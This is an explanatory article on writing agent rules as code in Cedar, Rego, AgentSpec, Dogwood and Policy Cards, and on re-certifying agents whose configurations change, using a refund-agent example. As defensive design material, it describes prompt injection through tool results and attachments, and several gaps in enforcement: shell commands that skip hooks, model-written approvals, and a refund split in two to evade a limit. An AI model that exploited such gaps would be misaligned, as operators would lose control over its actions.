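# Policy as code and re-certification for AI agents whose configurations change

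## What agent policies and certificates are

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps. An agent policy is a set of rules about which actions the agent may take. Policy as code means writing these rules in a formal language, keeping them under version control, testing them like software and having a machine evaluate them. A certificate is an assessor's dated statement that a named configuration of an agent met stated requirements under stated conditions. Policy as code developed in security engineering and cloud operations, while certification developed in auditing, and for most software the two could be kept separate. Agents bring them together because an agent's behaviour depends on many parts, any of which its operator or a supplier can replace after the assessment.

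### The agent loop and the configuration

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, developers wrap it in a program called a harness, which reads the model's output and runs the functions it requests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the resulting loop in its documentation. The model receives an instruction, descriptions of its tools and the conversation so far. It replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured request to run a function with named arguments. The harness runs the function and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. In Anthropic's example, an agent asked to fix the failing tests in a file runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports back. Complex tasks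 can take dozens of calls. *Agent Loop*, in the documentation for the Strands Agents toolkit, describes the same cycle.

For example, an online retailer might run a customer-service agent on one named version of a language model, with written instructions and three tools that let it read an order, issue a refund and send an email. A staff member must approve any refund of $500 or more, but the agent can issue smaller ones without approval. If a customer writes that a $120 lamp arrived broken, the agent reads the order, proposes a refund call with the order number and the amount, receives the confirmation and emails the customer.

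Real products have similar rules. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, documentation from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a refund tool that only a user named John may use. The written requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the code allows only amounts below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The mismatch affects only that amount, but an assessor who read only the prose would vouch for a rule that the software does not apply.

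The configuration of the refund agent is everything that fixes how it behaves.

| Part | In the refund agent | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One dated release of a language model | The supplier retires it and the retailer moves to the next |
| Instructions | Text on tone, returns and the refund limit | A manager adds a line about goodwill refunds |
| Tools | Read order, issue refund, send email | A developer adds a tool that issues store credit |
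| Permissions | Credentials for one country's orders | An administrator extends them to a second country |
| Memory | Notes from earlier conversations | The agent saves a note that a customer deserves leniency |
| Surrounding software | Harness, order database, payment service | An update shortens the history that the model receives |
| Policy set | The coded $500 rule | Someone raises the limit to $800 |

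Published lists of the parts of a configuration differ. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on assurance for agents at financial firms, includes the hosting environment, the accountable owner and the time when the configuration was in force. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) adds learned skills, routing and subagents. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) also counts decoding (the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into words), retrieval, filters and caching. If a list omits a part, that part can change without anyone treating it as a configuration change.

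Even the model name in a configuration may not specify an exact version. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log with one field for the model the operator requested and another for the model that actually ran. In its sample entry, only the name of the model that ran includes a date. A retailer that requests only the undated name may later get a newer release without having edited any files.

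### A rule in the instructions and a rule outside the model

The retailer can put the $500 limit in the agent's instructions, as text the model reads with everything else. The model will often comply, but nothing stops it if it doesn't. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that operators should treat the model as untrusted because language models do not robustly distinguish commands from data, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a message or a tool result (a prompt injection). AWS sells the alternative, and the post provides no measurements to support its argument. Instructions can also fail without an attacker. When a conversation outgrows the model's available space, Anthropic's software replaces older messages with a summary, and the company warns that specific instructions from early on may be lost. It advises developers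 to keep lasting rules in a file that the software inserts again on every request.

The retailer can also put the limit in a program that inspects each refund call before the harness runs it. A tool call is only a request until some software executes it, so the program can block any refund of $500 or more that has no approval on record. In Anthropic's system, the model then receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A check made while the agent runs, before the action takes effect, is a runtime check. Anthropic's guide to hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed points, gives a simple example. A script compares the path of each file the agent tries to edit with a list of protected files, and blocks the edit if it finds a match.

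A check that runs outside the agent's model can still be unpredictable. The file script is deterministic, so it always returns the same result for the same input and recorded state. But the same guide also describes hooks that send the question to a second language model, which can make mistakes and return different results for the same input.

A deterministic check also depends on where its facts come from. AWS's engineers separate facts in the user's signed login token, which the model cannot alter, from arguments that the model writes into the tool call. In the refund example, the model writes the amount, but this does little harm because the payment service pays the same amount that the check tested. If the retailer allowed larger refunds for damaged goods and took the word "damaged" from the tool call, however, the model could get the higher limit by writing that word, even if the lamp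 was not broken.

### From cloud infrastructure to agents

Runtime checks separate deciding from enforcing, a division that predates language models. Shajari traces it to access control, where the XACML standard formalised separate roles for administering policies, deciding on requests and enforcing the decisions. Attribute-based access control then made decisions sensitive to context, and zero-trust architectures made them continuous. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a policy decision point as the component that evaluates the applicable policies to decide on access, and a policy enforcement point as the component that enforces those decisions when someone requests a protected resource. For agents, these components are called the policy engine and the enforcement point. The policy engine is the program that takes a proposed action and the rules and returns a decision. The enforcement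 point is where the action is held until the engine has decided.

The phrase "policy as code" has a different origin, in cloud infrastructure management. Teams had begun to describe servers and networks in files that software then applied, instead of setting each one up by hand, a practice called infrastructure as code. HashiCorp (2017), which makes such software, released a framework called Sentinel under the label "policy as code", and its co-founder Mitchell Hashimoto presented it as the next phase after infrastructure as code. Operators could change infrastructure with a few commands, but in organisations with governance requirements they had to go through ticket queues. HashiCorp argued that writing policies as code could remove the queues while still enforcing the policies.

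*What is policy as code (PaC)?*, an IBM explainer by Chrystal R. China (2026), gives the example of a company that wants every web service to use the encrypted protocol HTTPS. An engineer writes the rule in a file, a colleague reviews it, and automatic tests run before it takes effect. Then, whenever a developer proposes a change, the build software extracts each service's protocol and sends it to the policy engine. If the engine returns "deny", the change is blocked and the developer sees the reason.

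Extending this to agents took little conceptual work because a tool call is already structured data. Kainan and Hershman describe how Open Policy Agent, a widely known policy engine, receives structured data from a caller and returns a decision, leaving enforcement to others. An engine can compare a tool call's amount with 500 as readily as it compares a protocol with HTTPS. In China's example, the engine examines a developer's proposed change before deployment, whereas with an agent it examines every action during operation. Kainan and Hershman note that a deterministic check can't settle a claim that requires more than comparing fields, such as whether a code change matches a requirement written in prose. Similarly, an engine can check the amount of a refund but not whether the customer deserves it.

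Commercial products now follow this design. One of them, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It enforces rules at a gateway between the agent and its tools, and security teams can edit those rules without touching the agent's code. An assessor therefore can't assume that the limits on an agent are unchanged because its code is, so the policy set belongs in the configuration. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, rules can also take account of earlier actions in the same session and keep a running total under a budget. This matters for the retailer because two refunds of $450 on one order would each pass a rule that checks only single calls.

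An enforcement point controls only the traffic that passes through it. Anthropic warns that a hook attached to the file-editing tools will not run when the agent changes a file through a shell command. Similarly, if the refund agent could reach the payment service by a second route, the $500 rule would not be enforced on requests sent that way, even if it were written correctly.

### What a certificate covers

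An assessor who writes "the refund agent is safe" has certified nothing that anyone could check. Hsu and colleagues replace such a statement with a narrower one, which they call an Agent Reliability Profile: a given deployment functions reliably within a defined operating boundary. They write the boundary of a deployment D as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the degree of autonomy, O the domain in which the agent operates, A⁺ and A⁻ the classes of action that it may and may not take, and C the controls that contain it. For the refund agent, T would be a tier at which the agent handles the whole task and turns to a person on defined triggers. O might be consumer orders in one country. A⁺ would hold reading orders, sending emails to the customer and refunding less than $500, while A⁻ would hold larger refunds without approval, and C would name the gateway and its rule. The complete Profile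 adds the evidence, the minimum performance levels, the period and conditions of validity, and the identity of the issuer.

The scheme is attractive because each term can turn out false in its own way. The claim about autonomy fails if the approval logs show that staff click "yes" by reflex. The claim about the domain fails if the agent carries on after leaving it. The claim about actions fails if the agent's credentials allow actions outside A⁺, and the claim about controls fails if a documented control is missing from the running system. Failure on a safety minimum blocks the Profile, even if the average is good. Hsu and colleagues also grade the evidence by who produced it. A firm may assert the claim from its own records, test it in its own environment, or have a qualified independent assessor run the same tests, which is the only option that gives customers and regulators a judgement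 from outside the firm.

Certificates for agents already exist, and they tend to follow a fixed schedule. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a customer-service agent vendor, describes one that applies to a specific system or product, lasts twelve months and requires technical tests at least every three months. AIUC, the company behind that standard, has urged the Financial Stability Board to recommend conclusions that are specific to a deployment and subject to refresh. But if the retailer changed its model the day after a quarterly test, the next scheduled test could be almost three months away. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes that each certificate state the conditions it depends on, such as model version, safety configuration and deployment route, along with criteria for a material change, meaning one that calls for re-evaluation. It concedes that there is no consensus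 yet on what should trigger re-certification for AI, whereas financial auditors have materiality thresholds.

Conditions of use need separate treatment because they can change while the configuration stays the same. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* distinguishes the two because each kind of change can invalidate a different part of an assessment. Shajari describes a trading agent that assessors evaluated under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption breaks those assumptions even though the model, tools and credentials have not changed. A product recall that brings in thousands of angry messages might similarly break the assumptions behind the refund agent's assessment.

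### How checks and certificates depend on each other

Suppose that during testing the refund agent's model sometimes proposes a $700 refund without approval, and the gateway blocks it each time. The assessor can truthfully certify that the agent issues no such refunds, but only because the gateway blocks them. If an administrator disconnects the gateway, the certificate is no longer justified, even though the model behaves just as it did in the tests.

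Replacing the model has a different effect. The gateway still stops a $700 refund, because its rule checks the amount regardless of which model proposed it. But the evidence about the agent's conduct below $500 may no longer apply, since a new model may pay customers whom the old one would have refused, all without breaking the rule. Hsu and colleagues make the same distinction for platforms on which firms build many agents. A platform's Profile attests only to containment, not to the quality of any agent's work. Agents on the platform can rely on it in their own Profiles, but if the platform's claim fails, all of those Profiles become void.

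Changes to tools and rules can undo a certificate with less warning. If the refund agent is given a tool for issuing store credit, a rule that names only the refund tool will not limit the new one. The agent could then give away $2,000 in credit unless the policy engine denies actions that no rule mentions. Edits to rules can also mislead, as an example from AWS's engineers shows. A policy allows bulk discounts unless the order contains limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition so that the exception applies only when the order also exceeds 200 units. The policy is longer and looks stricter, but it now allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old version blocked.

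*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) takes the broad view that every update to a model, its surrounding software or its tools may alter the risks and so invalidate fixed evidence. Taken literally, this would require the retailer to return to its assessor after changing the greeting in its email template. Hsu and colleagues instead call for sorting changes into those that void a Profile, those that require partial retesting and those that do not affect the claim. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which category a change belongs to. In some industries, the law also imposes separate duties after a change.

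### Permission, certification and monitoring

When the agent proposes to refund $120 for the lamp, the policy engine returns a permission for that one call. The permission doesn't show whether anyone has ever assessed the agent. It can also become outdated. Shajari describes a trading order that waits in a queue with valid permission while new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit. A program that doesn't recheck the order will execute it even though the permission is no longer valid. Shajari proposes numbering each successive state of the agent's authority and having the enforcement point reject any action that carries an old number. The tests of this method covered only trading and used a simulated broker.

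Certification applies to an agent's configuration and does not authorise any particular refund. A certified agent still has to pass the policy check on every call. An uncertified agent may also pass, because the engine in the example checks only the amount and the approval. An operator who wants certification to affect the check has to include the certificate's status in the engine's inputs.

Monitoring continues to check the agent after release. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes a modest form in which the operator maps what the agent depends on, sets minimum conditions for its readiness, and runs checks on a schedule or after a relevant change. The stated aim is to catch operational failures before users rely on degraded output, not to prove that an open-ended agent is correct. At the retailer, monitoring might reveal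 that average refunds have doubled since a model update. That would be a reason to tighten the limit or call the assessor back, but those refunds would already have been paid.

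## How a rule for an agent is written as code

### The refund rule in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source authorization language that AWS developed, and the AgentCore gateway evaluates Cedar rules on each tool call. The retailer's refund limit takes six lines:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };
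```

The first word is the effect, either `permit` or `forbid`. The parentheses contain the scope, which selects the requests that the rule covers. The principal is whoever makes the request, here the refund agent. The action is the operation, a call to the refund tool. The resource is what the principal wants to act on, which in AgentCore is the gateway in front of the tool, not the order or the money. The `when` clause adds a condition. It can also read the context, which carries the remaining facts about the request, including the arguments that the model wrote into the tool call. *AutoCedar* (2026) gives the general form:

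effect (principal, action, resource) [when φ₁] [unless φ₂]

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are conditions that are true or false, and the square brackets mark optional parts. If the `unless` condition is true, the rule does not apply.

AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* has a longer version of almost the same rule, because AgentCore identifies callers by their login tokens. The scope covers any authenticated user, and the condition checks that the user has a `username` tag before checking that its value is "refund-agent". The first check is needed because reading a missing tag causes an error, and Cedar skips a rule whose condition ends in an error. Skipping a `permit` is safe because it grants nothing, but if a mistake in a `forbid` causes Cedar to skip it, a forbidden action can get through.

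The engine then has to combine the rules. As *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes it, the authorizer evaluates every rule against the request r and applies one formula:

Allow(r) ⇔ (some permit rule is true of r) and (no forbid rule is true of r)

In every other case it returns Deny. Suppose that the payment service develops a fault and the retailer freezes refunds by adding a second rule, `forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource);`, with no condition. Working through some requests by hand gives these results:

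| Request from the refund agent | `permit` rule | `forbid` rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of $120, no freeze | True | Absent | Allow |
| Refund of $700, no freeze | False, since 700 is not below 500 | Absent | Deny |
| Store credit of $2,000 through a new tool | False, since the action differs | Absent | Deny |
| Refund of $120 during the freeze | True | True | Deny |

Cedar denies the $700 refund and the store credit because no rule permits them, although no rule forbids them. This default also blocks a newly added tool until a rule permits its use. In the last row, a `permit` rule and a `forbid` rule both apply, and Cedar denies the request because `forbid` overrides `permit` regardless of their order in the file. Whoever freezes refunds therefore does not need to find every `permit` that colleagues have written. Exceptions are more awkward, because if managers should still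 be able to issue refunds during the freeze, the exception has to go into the `forbid` rule itself.

The six lines also deny a $700 refund that a staff member has approved, because they contain nothing about approval. A second `permit` could cover approved refunds, but the engine would need to get the approval from a source other than the tool call, because the model could write an approval into the call itself.

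### The same rule in Rego

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent. The refund rule, including the freeze, could look like this:

```
package shop.refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.agent == "refund-agent"
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    input.arguments.amount < 500
    not refunds_frozen
}

refunds_frozen if data.settings.freeze == true
```

Every line inside the braces must hold for the block to make `allow` true. A second `allow` block would add another way for a request to be permitted. `input` is the document the caller sends with each request. `data` holds facts the operator has loaded into the engine.

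The decisions match Cedar's, but Rego leaves the policy author to define much of what Cedar builds in. Rego has no built-in principal, action or resource, and the names after `input` are whatever the caller and the author agree on. Denial by default depends on the `default` line. Without it, the engine returns no value for the $700 refund, and the calling program must treat a missing value as a refusal. Rego also has no `forbid` effect, so the freeze takes precedence only because the author put `not refunds_frozen` inside the `allow` block. If a colleague adds a second `allow` block without that line, refunds that match it will bypass the freeze. However, a Rego rule can return more than a yes or no, such as a list of reasons for a refusal, and it can search lists and add up totals.

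Cedar's designers deliberately gave up some of that power. Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, so evaluation always ends, and AWS says that in common cases it takes O(n) time, or time proportional to the size of the input. The restrictions also make it possible to translate rules into formulas that a machine can analyse. Cedar's own developers compared it with Rego and a third language, OpenFGA, in *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language. They judged Cedar's policies equally or more readable, which they acknowledged was subjective, and measured far better performance.

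### Rules that choose a response: AgentSpec

Cedar returns Allow or Deny and leaves the rest to the surrounding software. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed a small language for agents in which the rule also sets out what happens next. Each rule has a name, a trigger, a check and one or more responses. In this notation, a rule for large refunds would be:

```
rule @inspect_large_refund
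trigger issue_refund
check
  amount_at_least_500
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is an event. The general events are a change in the agent's surroundings, an action the agent is about to take, and the end of its task. Developers can add events for their own field, such as a red light for a self-driving car. The check is a list of predicates, each either true or false. If the event occurs and every predicate is true, the software carries out the responses under `enforce`.

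The grammar offers four responses to a violation. `user_inspection` pauses the agent and asks the user whether to go ahead, and a refusal ends the task. `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule its plan violates and has it plan a corrective action. `invoke_action` runs an action that the rule's author chose beforehand. `stop` ends the task. If a $700 refund violates a rule, `invoke_action` might open a ticket for a manager, while `llm_self_examine` might lead the model to offer a replacement lamp or to split the refund into two of $350. With `llm_self_examine`, the check is deterministic, but the response depends on a language model.

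A Cedar `permit` describes acceptable requests, and the engine refuses everything else. An AgentSpec rule instead describes a problem, and the agent proceeds unless a rule fires. Under AgentSpec, the agent could therefore use the new store-credit tool without limit until somebody wrote a rule for it.

The rule language also doesn't define the predicates. `amount_at_least_500` is only the name of a Python function, which a developer has to write or let a language model write. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a household robot may pour water only onto things that can safely get wet. The predicate looks the target up in a list of such things, so someone who reviews the rule without the list learns little about what the robot may do.

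### Rules about more than one call

Suppose the retailer wants to refund no more than $1,000 to one customer per day, and the agent sends three identical calls, each refunding $450 to the same customer. The first two bring the total to $900 and the third would bring it to $1,350, so the engine should allow the first two and deny the third. But a Cedar rule's decision depends only on the request it receives, so a rule that checks only the call must treat all three the same way. A ban on sending email after reading a restricted file has the same problem, since the email call may have identical arguments whether or not the agent opened the file.

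One remedy is to keep the total elsewhere and supply it with each request. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that Cedar is stateless by design and that operators often pair it with an entity store, a collection of facts about people and things. A condition that adds the new amount to the customer's total for the day would then work, as long as another program keeps the total correct.

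Dogwood, which AWS open-sourced in mid-2026, moves this bookkeeping into the policy engine. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and Dogwood adds a `when temporal` clause that can refer to earlier events. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), the interpreter turns each temporal condition into a context field, fills the field from the event history and passes it to Cedar for the decision. The conditions use a subset of metric first-order temporal logic, which can express that something happened within a given time or has held since some event, and can limit the condition to particular values such as one customer's number.

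With AWS's long identifiers shortened, the email rule would be:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h Action::"read_file"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.restricted: true
  }
};
```

The rule blocks an email if, in the past 24 hours, the file tool returned a result marked as restricted. The file tool must supply that mark. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* explains that a call can leave three kinds of event in the history: a request, a response if the tool succeeds, and an error if a rule denies the call or the tool fails. Only responses contain the tool's output.

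The refund cap needs a sum:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum x for (x: Long), (k: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h
        (Action::"issue_refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.customerId: context.input.customerId,
          input.amount: x
        } && tp(k)))) == spent
    && spent > 1000
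};
```

The expression adds up the amounts of this customer's refund requests from the past 24 hours, including the current one, and blocks the call if the total exceeds $1,000. For the three $450 refunds, the totals are $450, $900 and $1,350, so it blocks the third call.

The word `request` in that rule is easy to get wrong. InfoQ repeats an AWS example in which an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. If the rule sums responses, it finds none because no transfer has finished, so all three go through. If it sums requests, the third fails. Both versions would pass a test that sends the transfers one after another.

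AWS's *Temporal policies* includes a rule that permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came back within the previous hour. The retailer could write the approval of a $700 refund in the same way, matching the order number and the amount. But the agent could then reuse one approval until the hour is up. A stricter AWS pattern permits a transfer only if no other transfer has completed since the latest approval. This pattern has to check responses, because a rule that checked requests would find the current request and block it. As in the $2,000 example, two transfers sent together could therefore both pass on one approval, before either had completed.

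The service also limits what "per day" and "per customer" can mean. The longest window is 24 hours, counted back from the request, so the rule cannot reset at midnight. Dogwood's planned features include windows tied to the clock. The history covers only one session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session has an empty history, so a customer who starts a second conversation could get another $1,000 unless the retailer's software keeps both conversations in one session. AWS warns that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller.

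When an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, the service ends every open session that the engine's temporal policies govern, because the recorded history no longer matches the rules. The next request fails, and the agent must start a new session with no history. An administrator who corrected an unrelated temporal rule would also erase the running totals and any record that the agent had read a restricted file.

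### What software can check before the agent runs

Some faults in a rule can be found before an agent makes any calls. The simplest check compares the rule with a schema, a list of the tools, their arguments and the type of each argument. AgentCore generates the schema from tool descriptions in the format of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A rule fails this check if it misspells an argument, as in `context.input.amuont`, or compares an amount with a word. Errors like these would otherwise make Cedar skip a `forbid` rule in operation. But according to Cedar's documentation, validation is optional and the engine can evaluate rules that don't pass it, so an assessor should ask whether the operator ran the validator.

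A second group of checks examines what the rules mean. A program called a symbolic compiler translates them into a formula, and a solver then searches for a request that makes the formula true. If the solver proves that there is none, the result holds for every possible request, including those that no tester would have thought of. Write p for a `permit` rule, f for a `forbid` rule, and *old* and *new* for two versions of the whole rule set:

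| The solver looks for a request r where | If no such request exists |
|---|---|
| p(r) is true | The rule never applies |
| r is in p's scope and p(r) is false | The rule permits everything in its scope |
| p(r) is true and f(r) is false | The `forbid` rule cancels the `permit` rule entirely |
| *new* allows r and *old* denies it | The edit permits nothing new |
| *old* allows r and *new* denies it | The edit blocks nothing that was allowed before |

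AWS gives an example of each kind of fault. A refund rule that requires the customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum" can never apply, and its author probably meant "or". A rule that allows a discount on orders of at least 100 units or fewer than 100 units allows it on every order. If one rule allows gold customers refunds below $100 and another forbids gold and platinum customers refunds below $500, the first has no effect. AgentCore does not attach a rule set to a gateway if its analysis detects such errors.

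The checks in the last two rows of the table together compare two versions of the rules. If an administrator raises the refund limit from $500 to $800, the solver finds a request that only the new version allows, such as a refund of $650, and none that only the old version allows. The tool then reports that the new rules are more permissive for refunds and equivalent for every other action. This is far more useful to an assessor than a list of altered lines, because it distinguishes an edit that rearranges the rules from one that loosens them. The solver can also catch differences that tests miss. A test suite with only refunds of $120 and $700 would not distinguish `amount < 500` from `amount <= 500`, because both give the same answers for those amounts. The solver would find the refund of exactly $500, which only the second rule allows.

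According to InfoQ, formal analysis no longer works on a rule set that uses Dogwood's temporal conditions, which is why AWS built a separate language rather than extending Cedar. A retailer that wants the daily cap therefore cannot prove what its next edit changes.

Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a newer AWS service, still in preview in December 2026, that flags conflicting rules and, before a team accepts a change, shows which recorded tool calls the change would block. Unlike the solver, replaying past calls can show how many ordinary refunds a stricter rule would have stopped. But the replay covers only calls the agent has already made, and a newer model may propose different ones.

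### What the proofs about Cedar cover

AWS promotes these products with the language of proof. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* reports that chief executive Matt Garman claimed at the launch of Greenlight that mathematical logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. The proofs about Cedar do not support a claim that strong.

Cedar's developers modeled the language's design in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved properties of that model. For instance, a request is always denied if it meets the conditions of a `forbid` rule, and is never allowed unless it meets the conditions of a `permit` rule. A rule that passes the validator also cannot fail because of a type error, such as comparing an amount with a word.

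*How We Built Cedar* also describes the translation into formulas as sound, complete and decidable. Soundness means that if the solver reports no difference between two rule sets, there is none. Completeness means that any difference it reports is real, and decidability means that some procedure always reaches an answer. With *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, AWS released the tools that perform this analysis. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) dates the announcement of a compiler verified in Lean to June 2025.

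The production engine is a separate program written in Rust. AWS checks it against the Lean model by differential testing, which feeds the same inputs to both and looks for differences in their outputs. These tests can give good grounds for confidence, but they are not a proof about the Rust code.

Even a flawless engine can't establish whether the retailer has the right rule. In the earlier example, the prose sets the refund limit at "$500 or less", but the code requires an amount below 500. The coded rule still passes every check described above because it matches the schema, applies to some requests and not others, and conflicts with nothing. The solver can compare it with another formal rule, but not with the sentence in the policy manual or with what the manager who wrote that sentence meant. Garman's claim about misinterpretation fails at this step, especially because Greenlight uses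 a language model to draft rules from a company's documents.

Garman also argued that an agent that errs in 0.1% of steps completes 1,000 steps without error only about 35% of the time (0.999 to the power of 1,000 is closer to 37%). A policy engine can prevent only the errors that a rule describes. If the agent refunds $120 to the wrong customer, the call still satisfies the refund rule, so the engine correctly allows it.

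### Policy Cards

An assessor also needs to know why a rule exists, who answers for it and what evidence should show that it worked, none of which the Cedar rule records. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a file that puts this information next to the rules. A Policy Card is a structured document in the JSON format, with a version number, that applies to one deployed system in one setting and jurisdiction. A rule in it could be:

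```
{
  "id": "AR-REFUND-500",
  "subject": "refund-agent",
  "action": "issue_refund",
  "resource": "consumer_order",
  "condition": "amount >= 500",
  "effect": "require_escalation"
}
```

The effect may be `allow`, `deny` or `require_escalation`, which would send the refund to a member of staff. The author can list the evidence that the rule requires, such as the approver's name. An exception to a rule must name its approver, give a reason and expire after a set period.

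Controls of this kind fill one of the card's ten sections. Others give the card's owner and dates, its scope, the laws and internal policies that apply, what the software must log, the performance limits whose breach counts as automatic failure, and how the card may change. The obligations section lists what the agent must always do in certain circumstances, such as notifying a customer. A permission rule cannot express these obligations because it can stop a call but cannot make the agent send one. Another section links parts of the card to provisions of the EU AI Act, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk framework.

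A validator checks the card before deployment. It rejects missing sections, unknown fields and malformed dates. It also tests some relations between sections: the card may not expire before it takes effect, the operator must keep logs for at least as long as the interval between reviews, and the evidence that a rule or an obligation requires must match the evidence that the monitoring section collects. The last check could catch a rule that requires an approver's name in a system that never logs one.

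The validator checks the rules themselves much less thoroughly. In the published schema a condition is plain text, so the validator accepts both "amount >= 500" and "amount >= 500 and amount < 100", although the second can never be true. For the links to laws, it requires at least one entry for each framework, but a person must still judge whether the control satisfies the provision. Mavračić's example cards for finance, healthcare and defence pass the validator, which tests their format but not any agent's conduct.

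Mavračić describes the card as kept with the agent and listing what the agent must and must not do. A card that the model only reads is an instruction like any other, so the operator also needs an enforcement point that applies the card's rules. Mavračić intends the card to be used this way too. He treats it as part of the deployed agent and expects auditors to compare successive versions. If the conditions are written in plain text, the comparison shows which lines changed, but the auditor still has to work out whether the new card allows more than the old one.

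## How actions are checked and blocked while the agent runs

### The path of one refund

A coded rule has no effect until a program intercepts the agent's calls and submits each one to the policy engine. AWS's *Policy Overview* traces this path for a refund of $450 on order 12345. The gateway receives the caller's login token and the tool call. The token contains a user number, the username "refund-agent" and the caller's role. The tool call contains the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount.

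The gateway combines the user's token and the tool call into one authorization request. It takes the principal from the user number in the token and attaches the token's other claims as tags. The tool's name becomes the action, and the arguments go into the context. The policy engine tests the request against its rules. Here the username matches and the refund of 450 is below the limit of 500, so the engine returns Allow and the gateway passes the call to the refund tool. A denied call never reaches the tool, and the service logs the decision either way.

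Google's gateway replaces a denied call in the model's reply with a refusal. Other designs refer the call to a person. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway that turns a risky call into a draft that has no effect until a reviewer approves it. For a deletion, the gateway works out in advance what the action would affect and ties the approval to the exact request with a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. If the agent then changes the target, the hash no longer matches and the gateway refuses the request. The gateway can also require idempotency, so that a repeated request takes effect only once. The retailer's one-hour approval for a $700 refund had none of these protections.

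### Facts and checks that the agent cannot edit

In the $450 refund, the identity comes from the token, but the model writes the order number. If the agent makes up an order number, a rule that tests only the amount will not detect the error. For a similar case in banking, AWS describes a rule that permits a transfer only to an account that a balance lookup returned earlier in the same session. The retailer could likewise permit refunds only on orders that the order tool has returned. The model would still write the number, but the engine would compare it with a record that the model did not write. The rule would not help if the agent had looked up two customers' orders and refunded the wrong one.

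When permission decisions rely on the session history, the history also needs protection. An agent that could write to it could supply the evidence used to permit its own actions. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's developers warn that operators need trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and must keep each customer's history separate.

Zhu and Wang apply the same principle to text. In their design, only the user's authenticated message and trusted data about the request can establish what the agent may do. Attachments, web pages, tool results, the agent's memory and its own earlier replies may help it plan, but they cannot extend its authority. If a user asks for a summary of an attachment and the attachment contains an instruction to export all records, the gateway hides or denies the export because the user asked only for a summary.

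The enforcement point has to be out of the agent's reach. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) builds on the reference monitor, an idea it traces to a 1972 US Air Force study. It assumes that an attacker may know the whole policy and control every command the agent proposes, but cannot alter or bypass the monitor. If an attacker can do either, even a correct rule gives no assurance. A check that runs inside the agent's program with the agent's credentials is hard to justify under this assumption, because whatever gains control of the agent may also gain control of the check.

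AWS and Google put their checks on the network. Google's *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes its gateway as the entry and exit point for all of an agent's interactions. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* adds that an operator must redeploy an agent to change the two settings that give it an identity and connect it to the gateway. An assessor can therefore treat the connection as fixed for one deployment.

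Other parts of the connection can still break unnoticed. Google's gateway forwards a model's reply to the policy engine only if the web path of the request matches a list in the configuration, and model suppliers use different paths. If the retailer listed only its current supplier's path and later switched suppliers, the engine would not check the new model's calls, even though its rules had not changed.

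### Judging the arguments of a call

An operator can attach one AgentCore policy engine to several gateways, and each rule then applies at every gateway its scope covers. This makes rules consistent across agents, but one edit can also change the limits on several certified agents at once.

The design works well for refunds because the arguments, an order number and an amount, specify almost everything the payment service will do. The details of the policy language still matter. Cedar, for example, has no floating-point numbers, so a retailer that refunds amounts that include cents has to use a decimal type with at most four decimal places.

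A rule can also use a score from outside the engine. In AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, the example rule forbids a call if a content filter scores the user's message above 0.7 for violence. The comparison with 0.7 is deterministic, but the filter's score can be wrong. An assessor who reads that AgentCore is deterministic should therefore check which rules depend on such scores.

When a tool runs shell commands or scripts, its arguments are a poor guide to what the call will do. The argument is program text, and its effect depends on which files are on the machine and what they contain.

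### Running the command in a disposable copy

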